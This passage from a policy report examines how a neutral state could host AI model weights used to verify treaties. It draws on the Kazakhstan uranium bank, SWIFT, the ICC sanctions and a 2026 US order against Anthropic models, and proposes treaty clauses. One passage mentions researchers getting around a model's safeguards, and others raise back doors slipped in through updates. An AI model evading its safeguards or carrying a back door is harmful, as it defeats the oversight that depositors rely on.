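| Storage building | Has exclusive use and may add locks, seals and monitoring equipment | Provides it, along with a licensed operator, the Ulba plant |
| Safety and security | May send missions to check that Kazakhstan applies IAEA standards | Regulates the site, polices it and plans for emergencies |
| Routine costs | Fuel, transport, its own staff and one euro a year for storage | Storage, electricity, heating and local staff |
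| Moving the bank abroad | Pays if the agreement expires or if the agency broke it | Pays if Kazakhstan broke it |

The agreement requires Kazakhstan to license the site and to let the asset leave, duties that immunity and inviolability do not include. Kazakhstan must ensure that the agency always has a licensed operator, and must find a way to provide the same services if the Ulba plant closes. It must also tell the agency at once about any change in its laws or in the operator's licence that might affect the bank. The agency's property is exempt from export bans and restrictions.

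Safety regulation could still give Kazakhstan some leverage. Its promise not to obstruct the storage or movement of the uranium is subject to the article on safety and security, so a regulator could delay a shipment by finding fault with the cylinders. The IAEA can answer such a claim with some authority because the agreement uses IAEA standards as the benchmark. A custodian of weights would have no comparable standards to cite, so the depositors would need to write the technical requirements for the data centre into the treaty.

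Kazakhstan must also supply services such as electricity, water and internet access. In a shortage, it must give the agency's needs the same priority as those of its most important government institutions. The 1946 UN Convention contains no such promise, which mattered when suppliers disconnected UNRWA's buildings in East Jerusalem.

The agency did not have to deliver any uranium until it was satisfied that the bank could operate. The first delivery came almost three years after the agreement entered into force, and in that time the plant built the store and Kazakhstan improved its nuclear regulations. Depositors of weights should insist on a similar condition, since they can demand changes to a site much more easily before the weights arrive.

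### Immunities, access and liability

The property clause repeats the UN Convention's ban on interference. It covers assets the agency owns and those it holds or manages in the course of its work. That wording would suit a custodian whose depositors kept title to the weights.

The uranium itself is inviolable, and so is any office the agency opens in Kazakhstan. The storage building is not on that list. Instead, Kazakhstan promises to restrict access to it. Outsiders normally need the Director General's consent to reach the uranium, but there are three exceptions:

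- Kazakh regulators carrying out inspections
- the Ulba plant's staff doing their contractual work
- Kazakh authorities responding to an emergency or the threat of one.

The plant must record every such visit and report it to the agency as soon as possible.

These exceptions are reasonable for uranium. Somebody has to check the cylinders for leaks, and a cylinder weighing more than a tonne is hard to remove unnoticed. The agency can also count the cylinders, weigh them and take samples. For AI weights, the same exceptions would defeat the purpose of the agreement. A regulator or technician might need only a short time with a running machine to install a device that copies the weights, and the record of the visit would come from a company under the host's control.

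The division of duties would therefore have to change. The host's police could still guard the fence, as they do in Oskemen, but the custodian's own staff should operate everything inside it. Host inspectors could examine the wiring, cooling and fire protection with the machines switched off and the weights encrypted.

If Kazakhstan believes that someone has abused an immunity, it must first consult the agency and then, if they disagree, go to arbitration. It may deny the immunity to the person concerned only after a finding of abuse, and it must not hinder the agency's core work by doing so. Israel had no such finding when it withdrew UNRWA's immunities. Arbitration could be slow. Once one side names its arbitrator, the other has up to six months to name its own, and the two arbitrators then have another six months to agree on a third, before anyone can ask the president of the International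 Court of Justice to step in.

The liability terms put most of the risk on Kazakhstan. An international protocol on nuclear damage governs claims from a nuclear accident, with Kazakhstan as the responsible state and the Ulba plant as operator. Kazakhstan must keep applying those rules to the bank even if it leaves the protocol. For other kinds of harm, each side is responsible for its own acts, and Kazakhstan is also responsible for the plant's. Kazakhstan must defend the agency, at its own expense and with no upper limit, against claims arising from the conduct of Kazakhstan's officials or the plant. It must also take out insurance that covers the agency.

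A host that must pay for its contractor's mistakes has a good reason to supervise the contractor. But money is a better remedy for lost uranium, which the agency could buy again, than for a lost secret. A tribunal would struggle to set damages for a copied verifier, so the depositors could agree on a large fixed sum in advance, though they would still have to prove that the host had copied it.

### Getting the uranium out of a landlocked country

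Kazakhstan is landlocked, and its promise to let the uranium leave does not bind its neighbours. The agency therefore needed separate treaties with the countries the trains would cross. It signed one with Russia on 18 June 2015, two months before the host agreement, and one with China on 5 April 2017.

The Russian agreement has no end date and makes the state nuclear corporation Rosatom responsible for carrying it out, according to FAOLEX's *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation*. It could enter into force only after the host agreement did, and the IAEA must tell Russia immediately if the host agreement ends or is suspended. The agency also needed a commercial transport contract, which it signed with the Russian company Tenex in September 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*.

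Both deliveries in 2019 depended on Russia. Orano shipped its uranium from France to Russia, and from there it went by rail to the Ulba plant. The journey took more than four weeks. Kazatomprom's uranium was mined in Kazakhstan but enriched in Russia. Jawerth quotes Marta Ferrari, the official in charge of the project, as saying the first journey gave the agency confidence in the route for future supplies. She said this before Russia invaded Ukraine, and the agency has not had to send any fuel out since the invasion.

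A right to withdraw an asset can therefore be used only if the host, at least one neighbour and a carrier cooperate. The Chinese agreement is valuable because it prevents Russia from trapping the fuel on its own. The route through China might also be the only usable one if Russia, a major supplier of enriched uranium, cut off a country's supply. That is one of the likelier emergencies, and the country could hardly count on Russian trains. However, no shipment through China is known, so the route is untested.

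Weights are much easier to move than uranium. The custodian could send an encrypted copy by cable or satellite, or give a disk to a courier. The host agreement already lets the IAEA use codes and sealed bags with diplomatic protection for its official communications, though depositors should state that these communications include the weights. A neighbouring country could block or record the traffic but could not read it. The chips needed to run the model are ordinary goods that a government can stop at a border, so a backup site should have its own before a crisis begins.

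Two features of the Kazakh arrangement would work badly for weights. The agency must give Kazakhstan a list of anything it wants to export at least 90 days in advance, and details of the route 30 days in advance. This is a minor inconvenience for uranium, but it would give a hostile host three months to freeze or copy the weights. Sending a copy of the weights abroad would also leave the original in the host country, unlike removing uranium. The depositors would need the right to export the weights without notice and then erase everything at the site.

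### The bank in 2026

Nobody is known to have drawn on the reserve. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that the Ulba plant said it had received no requests since the bank opened. In May 2026, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Offers the IAEA a Practical Option on Iran* still put the stock at 90 tonnes.

The host agreement's first ten-year term ends in January 2027. It renews automatically for another ten years unless one side gave notice at least a year earlier, and neither is known to have done so. In May 2026, Kazakhstan and the agency agreed on a plan to cooperate until 2036, which also suggests that both want to continue.

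During a term, either side can leave only with the other's consent or, if the other commits a serious breach, on a year's notice. This is firmer than Luxembourg's agreement with the Red Cross, which either party can end at any time on six months' notice. A verifier would benefit from a similar fixed term, because a host could not threaten to terminate the agreement whenever it wanted a concession. The risk of such threats would be greatest as each renewal deadline approached.

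IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said in May that Kazakhstan was willing to take Iran's stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade if Iran and the United States reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). The fuel bank could not accept this uranium under its host agreement, which covers uranium enriched to no more than 4.95%. The Times of Central Asia expects that Iran's material would need new legal documents, funding, custody rules and probably a separate building. No transfer is known as of early December 2026.

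### What the bank's record proves

The bank shows that an international organization can own strategic material in a host country while the host's police, regulators and nuclear industry look after it. No public report describes Kazakhstan interfering with the uranium in seven years. The arrangement also survived the breakdown in relations between Russia and several of the bank's donors after 2022, although the bank did not need Russia's help in that time.

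This is weak evidence that the treaty would restrain a host that wanted the asset, because Kazakhstan has had little reason to seize the uranium. The bank's entire budget, including running costs to 2036, was less than a thousandth of the Russian money at Euroclear. The IAEA could replace the uranium, and a country in need could turn to other sources, including a 120-tonne reserve that Russia keeps at Angarsk. Low-enriched uranium cannot be used in a bomb without much further enrichment. A seizure would also frighten the customers of Kazatomprom, the world's largest producer of natural uranium, and would gain Kazakhstan only enough fuel for one reactor's first load.

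Kazakhstan may become slightly more tempted to seize the bank's fuel. It is planning nuclear power plants, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev wants a national uranium reserve large enough to supply them for more than a century, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan aims for 100-year uranium reserve* (2026). The plants will need enriched fuel, which the bank contains. But Kazakhstan could still buy such fuel more easily than it could repair its reputation as a supplier after a seizure.

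A host would gain much more from seizing a verifier's weights than from seizing the fuel bank's uranium. There might be only one verifier that both depositors trust, and replacing it could require training and negotiating over a new model. A host could exploit a readable copy immediately, or sell what it learned to one of the depositors, without needing a fuel factory or a reactor. It would also risk less damage to its reputation, because the depositors might never learn of the theft, whereas the IAEA would notice a missing cylinder.

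Iran's highly enriched uranium would be a closer comparison, because several governments would care intensely about who held it and a host could not easily buy more. If Kazakhstan ever takes it, the custody agreement will deserve more attention from the designers of a weights treaty than the fuel bank agreement does.

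## Orders from states other than the host

A host agreement binds only the states that sign it. Other states can act against a custodian by giving orders to people and companies under their jurisdiction, such as the firm that stores a backup, a bank, a software supplier or the company that trained the model. The United States has the most power of this kind because so much of the world's banking, software and computing depends on American companies. It has used that power against a payment network in Belgium, a court in the Netherlands and one of its own AI developers.

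### SWIFT's copy in Virginia

SWIFT is a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. In 2001 it stored a copy of every message for 124 days at each of two data centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia, so that the service could continue if one failed.

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began sending subpoenas to SWIFT's American office to trace terrorists' money. No judge had to approve these administrative orders to hand over records. The Treasury did not need to ask Belgium or the Netherlands, because SWIFT's copy of the data in Virginia included payments between European banks. SWIFT had received 64 subpoenas by 2006. It complied, but negotiated limits under which analysts could search the data only in terrorism cases and SWIFT's representatives could watch the searches and stop them.

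The central banks that oversee SWIFT, led by Belgium's, learned of the subpoenas in 2002 but considered them outside their role. Most of SWIFT's customers found out in June 2006 from The New York Times and other newspapers.

Belgium's privacy commission concluded in September 2006 that SWIFT had broken Belgian data protection law, and the EU's data protection authorities reached a similar view in November. Belgian law had applied throughout but had not stopped any of the transfers. SWIFT would have risked penalties in the United States if it had refused to make them. In December 2008 the Belgian commission closed the case without a penalty, accepting that SWIFT had had little choice.

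Moving the data was more effective. SWIFT added a site in Switzerland, and from the start of 2010 it kept messages between European banks there and in the Netherlands. The US Treasury could no longer obtain them with a subpoena in Virginia, so it needed the EU's agreement. The European Parliament rejected the first deal in February 2010 and approved a revised one in July.

Under the agreement, which took effect on 1 August 2010, the Treasury sends each request to SWIFT with a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request is necessary and as narrow as possible. Once Europol approves it, the request binds SWIFT in Europe as well as in the United States. The Swiss site ended the United States' power to take the data unilaterally, but the EU then granted much of the same access through this agreement.

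The new safeguards were weaker than they looked. Europol's data protection supervisors reported in 2011 that the written requests were too vague to check properly. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that American intelligence had also been monitoring SWIFT's traffic directly. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the European Commission said it had found no breach.

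A verifier's backup could create the same weakness, so the custodian should keep no decryption keys in the country that holds the backup. An order there would then produce only an unreadable file. The EU's later agreement suggests that a host could keep its own officials out of the data centre and still negotiate access for an ally, so the host agreement should also forbid negotiating such access.

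SWIFT's customers can also lose access because of a foreign government's sanctions. In November 2018 SWIFT disconnected several Iranian banks after the United States restored sanctions on them. The EU had forbidden European companies to comply with those sanctions. SWIFT said it was protecting the stability of the financial system, and the EU called the decision regrettable but did not reverse it.

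### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people accused of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its 2007 headquarters agreement with the Netherlands protects its premises, archives and staff. The United States has never joined the court. In November 2024, the judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister.

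President Trump responded on 6 February 2025 with an executive order that allowed sanctions on the court's officials. The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first target. By the end of the year the United States had sanctioned eleven officials, eight of them judges. The Netherlands honoured its agreement, and nobody entered the building or seized a file.

The order freezes the officials' property in the United States and forbids Americans and American companies to provide them with money, goods or services. It also threatens sanctions against foreigners who give them material support. European banks need access to dollars, so some dropped the officials as customers even though no European law required it. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told Le Monde in November 2025 that American companies had closed his accounts. Expedia also cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within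 hours.

In the best-known incident, the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had at no point "ceased or suspended its services to the ICC", but acknowledged contacts with the court during a process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection from its services.

The two accounts could both be true, since Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one official lost his account. They leave open whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him. That question matters less to a custodian than its dependence on its suppliers, because a supplier that must obey sanctions can require a customer to cut off one colleague in order to keep service for everyone else.

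In April 2025, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise may deter a broad order, but the company would have to obey while the case was pending unless a judge intervened. In October 2025, the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a set of open-source programs from a company owned by the German government. Anyone can maintain open-source software, so Germany could not disable it the way a commercial supplier can close an account.

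The EU could have tried to help the court by extending the law it had used in 2018, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, but it had not done so by the end of 2025. The Iranian banks' experience suggests the law might have achieved little, because a bank that fears losing its dollar business will usually find another reason to drop a customer.

If the United States sanctioned a custodian's director because the verifier had reported an American violation, the immunities in the host agreement would still bind the host. But they would not oblige a bank to pay the director's salary or a supplier to repair the cooling system. The host could promise to provide banking through its own central bank and to supply essential services if companies withdrew. Each depositor could promise not to sanction the custodian, its staff or its suppliers for their work. The depositors'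 promise would be worth more because it addresses the sanctions themselves.

Replacing American hardware would be harder than replacing office software, because the leading AI chips are American designs. Nvidia also publishes the reference values and revoked-certificate lists that customers need to check its chips' attestation reports, which are evidence of which program a chip is running. If sanctions cut the custodian off from these, the verifier could keep running while the depositors lost some of their reasons to trust it. The custodian should store spare chips and agree in advance on a way to check them offline.

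### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including those in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

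Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

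The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, let the department inform a company that it needs a licence when an export might reach military intelligence in certain countries. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter.

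Such letters take effect at once, without publication or public comment. The department had often used them to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese customers, but Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

It is also doubtful whether using a model remotely is an export. A user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch". The department had advised since 2009 that access to software or computing over the internet was generally not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

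On 18 June, four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 act. The head of the department's export control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. No court is known to have ruled on that argument.

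The government then relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations, but only for Mythos 5. According to the second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had committed to work with the government on future releases. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable 5 returned gradually and Mythos 5 was cleared for American organizations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

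For eighteen days, a letter to one company stopped people around the world from using two models. The order worked so quickly because Anthropic controlled the servers. A custodian abroad with its own copy and its own machines could have kept running the model during the legal dispute. Rival states that share a verifier should therefore insist on depositing the complete file rather than accept remote access to a model on its developer's servers.

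### Controls on weights from 2025 to 2026

The legal case for export controls on AI weights is much stronger than the case for controls on access to a model. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. Sending them to a custodian in another country is more like mailing a blueprint abroad than answering a question over the internet.

The United States introduced its first specific control on weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Commerce Department rule, required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, to send them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within one. The bureau would presume against granting licences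 except for 18 partners, which included Japan, Germany and the Netherlands but not Switzerland or Luxembourg.

Organizations headquartered in those 18 countries could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. A custodian based in The Hague might have qualified, while one in Geneva would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule thus favoured close US allies as hosts, the states a US rival would be least likely to accept.

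The rule could have applied even if the verifier had been trained in a neutral country, because it also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American controls. Later fine-tuning on other machines did not exempt those weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that no one could train such a model without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology.

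Two kinds of lower-risk model were exempt. One was any model with published weights, but publishing a verifier's weights would let either side practise deceiving it. The other was any unpublished model no more capable than the best published one. A verifier could have qualified once published models caught up with it, though the depositors would probably want a newer model by then.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors, explains that the rule remained legally in effect, although many people described the announcement as a repeal. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case and that they still faced some risk.

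On 19 November 2026, a new rule formally repealed most of the 2025 framework, including the category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). ("BIS" here means the US Bureau of Industry and Security, not the Bank for International Settlements.) The claim over models trained abroad depended on that category, so it no longer applies.

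Despite the repeal, the department can still restrict the export of a particular model's weights by sending an "is informed" letter, and the Anthropic order shows that it is willing to do so without warning. The standards are also harder to predict than under the 2025 rule, which depositors could at least read before choosing a host. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models in August 2026 but declined to publish it.

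### Whether the training state could block a deposit

Suppose an American company trains a verifier for the United States and China, and the two governments choose a custodian in Switzerland. The United States could interfere with the arrangement at several points.

The United States could stop the deposit by requiring a licence before the file left the country. The ground it used against Anthropic would be easier to defend here, because the verifier would examine some of China's and America's most sensitive AI systems, and Chinese intelligence would plainly want a copy. A later administration that disliked the agreement could make that argument truthfully.

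An American order could not remove the file once it was in Switzerland. The United States could still forbid the company to send updates, fix faults or explain how the model works. Without updates, the verifier would remain useful for a while but gradually become less effective as new ways of hiding violations emerged. The depositors could reduce their dependence on the company by placing the training code, data and documentation with the custodian, so that the custodian's own engineers could update the model. Both states would want to inspect any update, whoever wrote it, because an update is an easy way to insert a back door.

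The nationality of the custodian's staff could also be a problem. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If Swiss or Chinese engineers helped to prepare the verifier at the company's offices, each might need permission. According to the Harvard Law Review, employees who work directly with weights are a much clearer case of such an export than ordinary users.

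Releasing a copy from Switzerland to China would count as a re-export, over which the United States also claims control. Swiss courts would not have to enforce that claim, but the custodian's American suppliers and any American employees would have to respect it. The United States could therefore punish a release that the treaty allowed, even if it could not prevent it.

Routine checks are the least certain case. The 2025 rule placed no new restrictions on using a model remotely, but the June 2026 letter treated remote use as an export. By the letter's reasoning, a Chinese inspector who queried the verifier would need an American licence. That reasoning is weak when the weights are already abroad and the only output is a short verdict, but the custodian might not want to challenge it in an American court.

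China could obstruct a deposit in similar ways if one of its companies trained the model. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, China added certain recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports. The change gave the Chinese government a say in whether a sale could include the algorithm. A state can thus impose a control after negotiations have begun and the other side has committed itself.

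The training state should therefore sign a standing permission before the other depositor relies on the model. The permission would need to cover the deposit, updates, staff, checks and any release under the agreed terms, and rule out later orders such as "is informed" letters. Congress could still override an American permission, because American courts apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty. The other depositor should insist that the custodian receive the complete file and confirm that it runs before any inspections start. If the model comes from a third country, that country must sign too.

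Exporting the chips also requires permission. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and restores earlier requirements for several groups of countries that include Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan. Some of the most plausible neutral hosts are on those lists. A second requirement applies worldwide to chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China.

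That second requirement would probably not apply to a verifier. Its threshold is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and about sixteen have enough memory for a one-terabyte model. But a regulator may count linked data centres together. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the rule materially narrows the earlier freedom to offer remote computing. A custodian that rented space from a large cloud company could be affected by that company's licensing problems, which is another reason to use a separate building.

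### Who operates the data centre

A state normally has authority over what happens on its territory, but it can also regulate its own companies abroad. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the warrant did not cover data stored in Ireland. Congress changed the law in 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. American providers must now produce data under their control wherever they store it, though they can ask a court to cancel some orders that conflict with foreign law.

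The effect depends on how many foreign data centres American companies run. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), Richardson, Yi and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, which the researchers used as a rough measure of computing power. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share of investment value was 56%. Chinese companies' share of the total value was 5%, though the researchers think this is an underestimate.

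These figures may understate American reach, because the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total, and American companies ran about three quarters of the rest by value. But the data end in 2024 and include projects that may never open, and investment only roughly indicates how many chips a building contains.

Authority over an operator is also different from control of the data. Richardson and colleagues stress that several governments may claim the same data centre, and that the outcome depends on their enforcement powers, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. An American operator that received an order from Washington could not send readable weights if only the depositors held the keys. It could still switch off the machines, as Anthropic did, or install software that would activate when the model was decrypted.

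Two rivals would need an operator that neither can command. Companies from the host country ran only 11% of the projects in the study by value. India, South Korea and South Africa each had more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, but missing information may explain part of that. It would be safer for the custodian to employ its own operators, which should be feasible because a verifier needs only a small data centre.

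In the Gulf, several states can have power over the same data centre. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build large AI data centres there. The host government controls the land and the power supply, American companies are expected to operate much of the equipment, and the chips need American licences. Saudi Arabia is also one of only five countries where Richardson and colleagues found a mix of American and Chinese operators.

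Brookings expects hosts to gain leverage that would be hard to undo, because a company that has spent billions on a building cannot easily leave. Hardware theft is a smaller danger and varies with the design. Nvidia's H100 chips are portable enough to smuggle, but some larger processors are much harder to steal.

A Gulf government that seized an American-run data centre would gain the machines but could lose its supply of new chips and repairs, which gives it a strong reason to leave American property alone. China, as a joint depositor, would have less reassurance, because the same dependence would make the host reluctant to refuse an American request. Qatar was in a similar position over the Iranian money in Doha. The risk of losing supplies would also do little to deter covert copying, because the American company might never notice it.

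The operator's nationality can attract an attack from a state that has no quarrel with the depositors. After the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026, Iran's state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Anything else stored there was exposed to the same attack, whoever owned it. A custodian should therefore not share a site with military customers, even if the host is neutral.

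## A host agreement for AI weights, tested on a crisis

A host agreement for a shared verifier should have four parties: the host state, the custodian and the two depositors. Luxembourg's agreements with Estonia and the Red Cross each have only two parties, which works because Estonia and the Red Cross are protecting their own data. A custodian holds the weights for others, and its director may not want to quarrel with the host state, so each depositor needs its own right to enforce the agreement.

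The table sets out eight clauses in plain words, each with a case that shows the need for it.

| Draft clause | Case behind it |
|---|---|
| Status: The weights, every copy and everything derived from them count as both archives and property of the custodian, whoever owns them, holds the keys or runs the machines. | The UN Convention, which protects archives and property in different words |
| No freeze: No ministry, court or parliament may freeze the weights, apply sanctions to the custodian, refuse it a licence or order a supplier to cut it off. | Russian reserves at Euroclear |
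| Instructions: Only representatives named in the treaty's register may instruct the custodian, whichever government the host recognises. Orders to release or alter the weights wait thirty days. If two people claim to speak for a depositor, approved checks continue and nothing else changes until the tribunal rules. | Venezuelan gold in London and Czechoslovak gold at the BIS |
| No compelled disclosure: No authority may make staff, contractors or suppliers testify about the weights, surrender keys or hide an order from the custodian. | Estonia's data embassy, whose treaty gives people no immunity |
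| Removal: The custodian may send an encrypted copy abroad without notice or a licence. It must erase the local copy if a listed event occurs, a backup is intact and either depositor asks. | The uranium fuel bank, which must announce exports 90 days ahead |
| Notice: The host may leave only on two years' notice, and every protection lasts until the custodian has removed or erased everything. | Red Cross data in Luxembourg, with six months' notice |
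| Arbitration: A standing tribunal decides all disputes, including claims of abuse, and can issue binding orders within 48 hours. Any party may apply. | The UNRWA compound, over which the UN could not sue |
| Matching promises: Each depositor accepts the same duties as the host, permanently licenses the deposit, and will not punish anyone for serving the custodian or ask another state to do so. | US sanctions on the International Criminal Court and the order to Anthropic |

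The thirty-day wait must not apply to erasure, or the host would have a month to act after the depositors had noticed the danger.

### Wording that states have already accepted

A court would probably treat the weights as archives even if the agreement didn't name them, but there is precedent for naming them explicitly. The Conseil fédéral suisse's *Protocole modifiant l'Accord* (2020), which amends the 1993 agreement between Switzerland and the Red Cross, adds a sentence extending inviolability to the organization's data by name, and cites the development of communications technology as the reason.

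The ban on freezes has precedents. In 1998 China agreed, for the Hong Kong office of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), that no executive, judicial or legislative action could freeze deposits entrusted to the bank. The BIS publishes the text in its collection of basic documents. Britain accepted similar wording in 2021. Two rivals could therefore show a prospective host that both China and a close American ally have signed such a clause.

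Both agreements also let the host apply "appropriate" safeguards for its security, and the bank's 1987 agreement with Switzerland has almost the same exception. A state that hosts AI weights will ask for one too. The depositors could accept it for dangers outside the building, such as a riot or a bomb threat, but it should give the host no right to read, copy or stop the model. The tribunal should decide whether a safeguard is appropriate, because a host that decided this for itself could use the exception to override the other clauses.

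The ban on secret orders addresses a problem that Raab-Gray and Marelli describe. Under agreements such as those the United States has signed with Britain and Australia, one country can order a service provider in the other to hand over a customer's data. Some of the laws behind these agreements also let a government forbid the provider to tell the customer, and a custodian that doesn't know about an order cannot object to it. Luxembourg promised to keep Red Cross data out of such agreements. It also promised, in the text printed by the Chambre des Députés, not to permit the use of Red Cross documents in legal proceedings without written consent. Depositors should ask for both promises.

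For arbitration, the 1930 convention on the BIS is a better model than the newer agreements. It sent disputes to a tribunal that another treaty had already provided for, let the other signatory governments bring claims against Switzerland, and allowed the parties to choose a single arbitrator. Under the BIS's *Host Country Agreement* with Britain, three months can pass before anyone may ask an outsider to fill empty seats on the tribunal. That agreement is more useful on termination, because it requires a year's notice and keeps the relevant protections in force for a further period while the bank winds up its affairs.

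### Making the promises binding at home

In some countries, a ratified treaty automatically becomes part of domestic law. In others, including Britain and Singapore, judges can apply it only after the country has legislated. Either process can be slow. According to the Chambre des Députés' *Dossier consolidé* (2023), Luxembourg's parliament approved the Red Cross agreement in July 2023, thirteen months after the signing. The depositors should keep the weights until the host has completed its process.

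They could also start with a shorter-term promise. Switzerland first accepted the 1930 convention for fifteen years and agreed to seek the Swiss people's consent to extend it for the life of the bank. The extension followed that June.

Judges and police could apply the clauses on status and testimony fairly easily, because these clauses tell them what they may not do. The others require changes to particular laws:

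- The no-freeze clause needs an exemption from sanctions law. Switzerland's Embargo Act, for example, lets the cabinet adopt the sanctions of the country's main trading partners.
- The rule on instructions needs a statute telling courts to follow the treaty's register, even if the foreign ministry recognises someone else.
- The right of removal needs a permanent export licence that covers model weights and encrypted traffic.
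- The notice clause needs a statute that delays any repeal until the two years are over.
- The arbitration clause needs a law that makes the tribunal's urgent orders enforceable against ministries and private companies.
- The matching promises need exemptions in both depositors' own export and sanctions laws.

### How a host could override them

A later statute could undo most of this. British judges apply an act of Parliament even if it plainly breaks a treaty. Swiss courts usually apply the treaty, but in the Schubert case of 1973 the Federal Supreme Court said it would follow a later statute if parliament had knowingly departed from the treaty. The Dutch constitution protects treaties better, because it requires courts to disregard any statute that conflicts with treaty provisions binding on everyone. The treaty would still bind all three states under international law, but police sent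 to seize the weights would be following domestic law.

Emergency powers are faster. The Swiss constitution lets the cabinet issue temporary orders, without parliament, to protect the country's interests or security. In 2011 the cabinet used this power to freeze assets linked to the fallen presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. Under the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007), the cabinet may also rescind a host agreement or revoke immunities if it finds abuse, and it does not need an arbitrator to confirm the finding. The act does not affect immunities that arise under international law, so a treaty that sends claims of abuse to arbitration first should prevail. The depositors should state this in the treaty.

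A host that admitted breaking the treaty could still plead necessity by claiming it had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility rule out this plea if the treaty excludes it, so the draft should exclude it. The same articles forbid a state to violate diplomatic archives as a countermeasure. A custodian's archives are not diplomatic, so the depositors would have to add an equivalent ban to the treaty.

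A host agreement cannot override a binding decision of the UN Security Council, however it is drafted. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' duties under the Charter prevail over their other treaties, and these duties include carrying out the Council's decisions. In 1992 Libya asked the International Court of Justice to protect its rights under an aviation treaty while Britain and the United States pressed it to surrender two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing. The Court refused because a Council resolution adopted two weeks earlier appeared to prevail over the treaty. The Council can also order states to transfer assets, not just freeze them. In 2003 it ordered states to transfer the former Iraqi government's frozen funds to a development fund for Iraq.

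The protection here depends on politics in the UN Security Council. The United States and China are permanent members, so either could veto an order against a verifier they shared, even if that state's own conduct had prompted the order. Two depositors without a veto would have to rely on friendly Council members.

### A war between the depositors

Suppose two rivals, A and B, have deposited a verifier under this treaty in a neutral country whose law resembles Switzerland's. The host's largest trading partner, C, is an ally of A and has not signed the treaty. A second country, closer to B, stores an encrypted backup. Each depositor holds part of the key. Both have authorised checks for the next year, and the custodian releases verdicts only in pairs.

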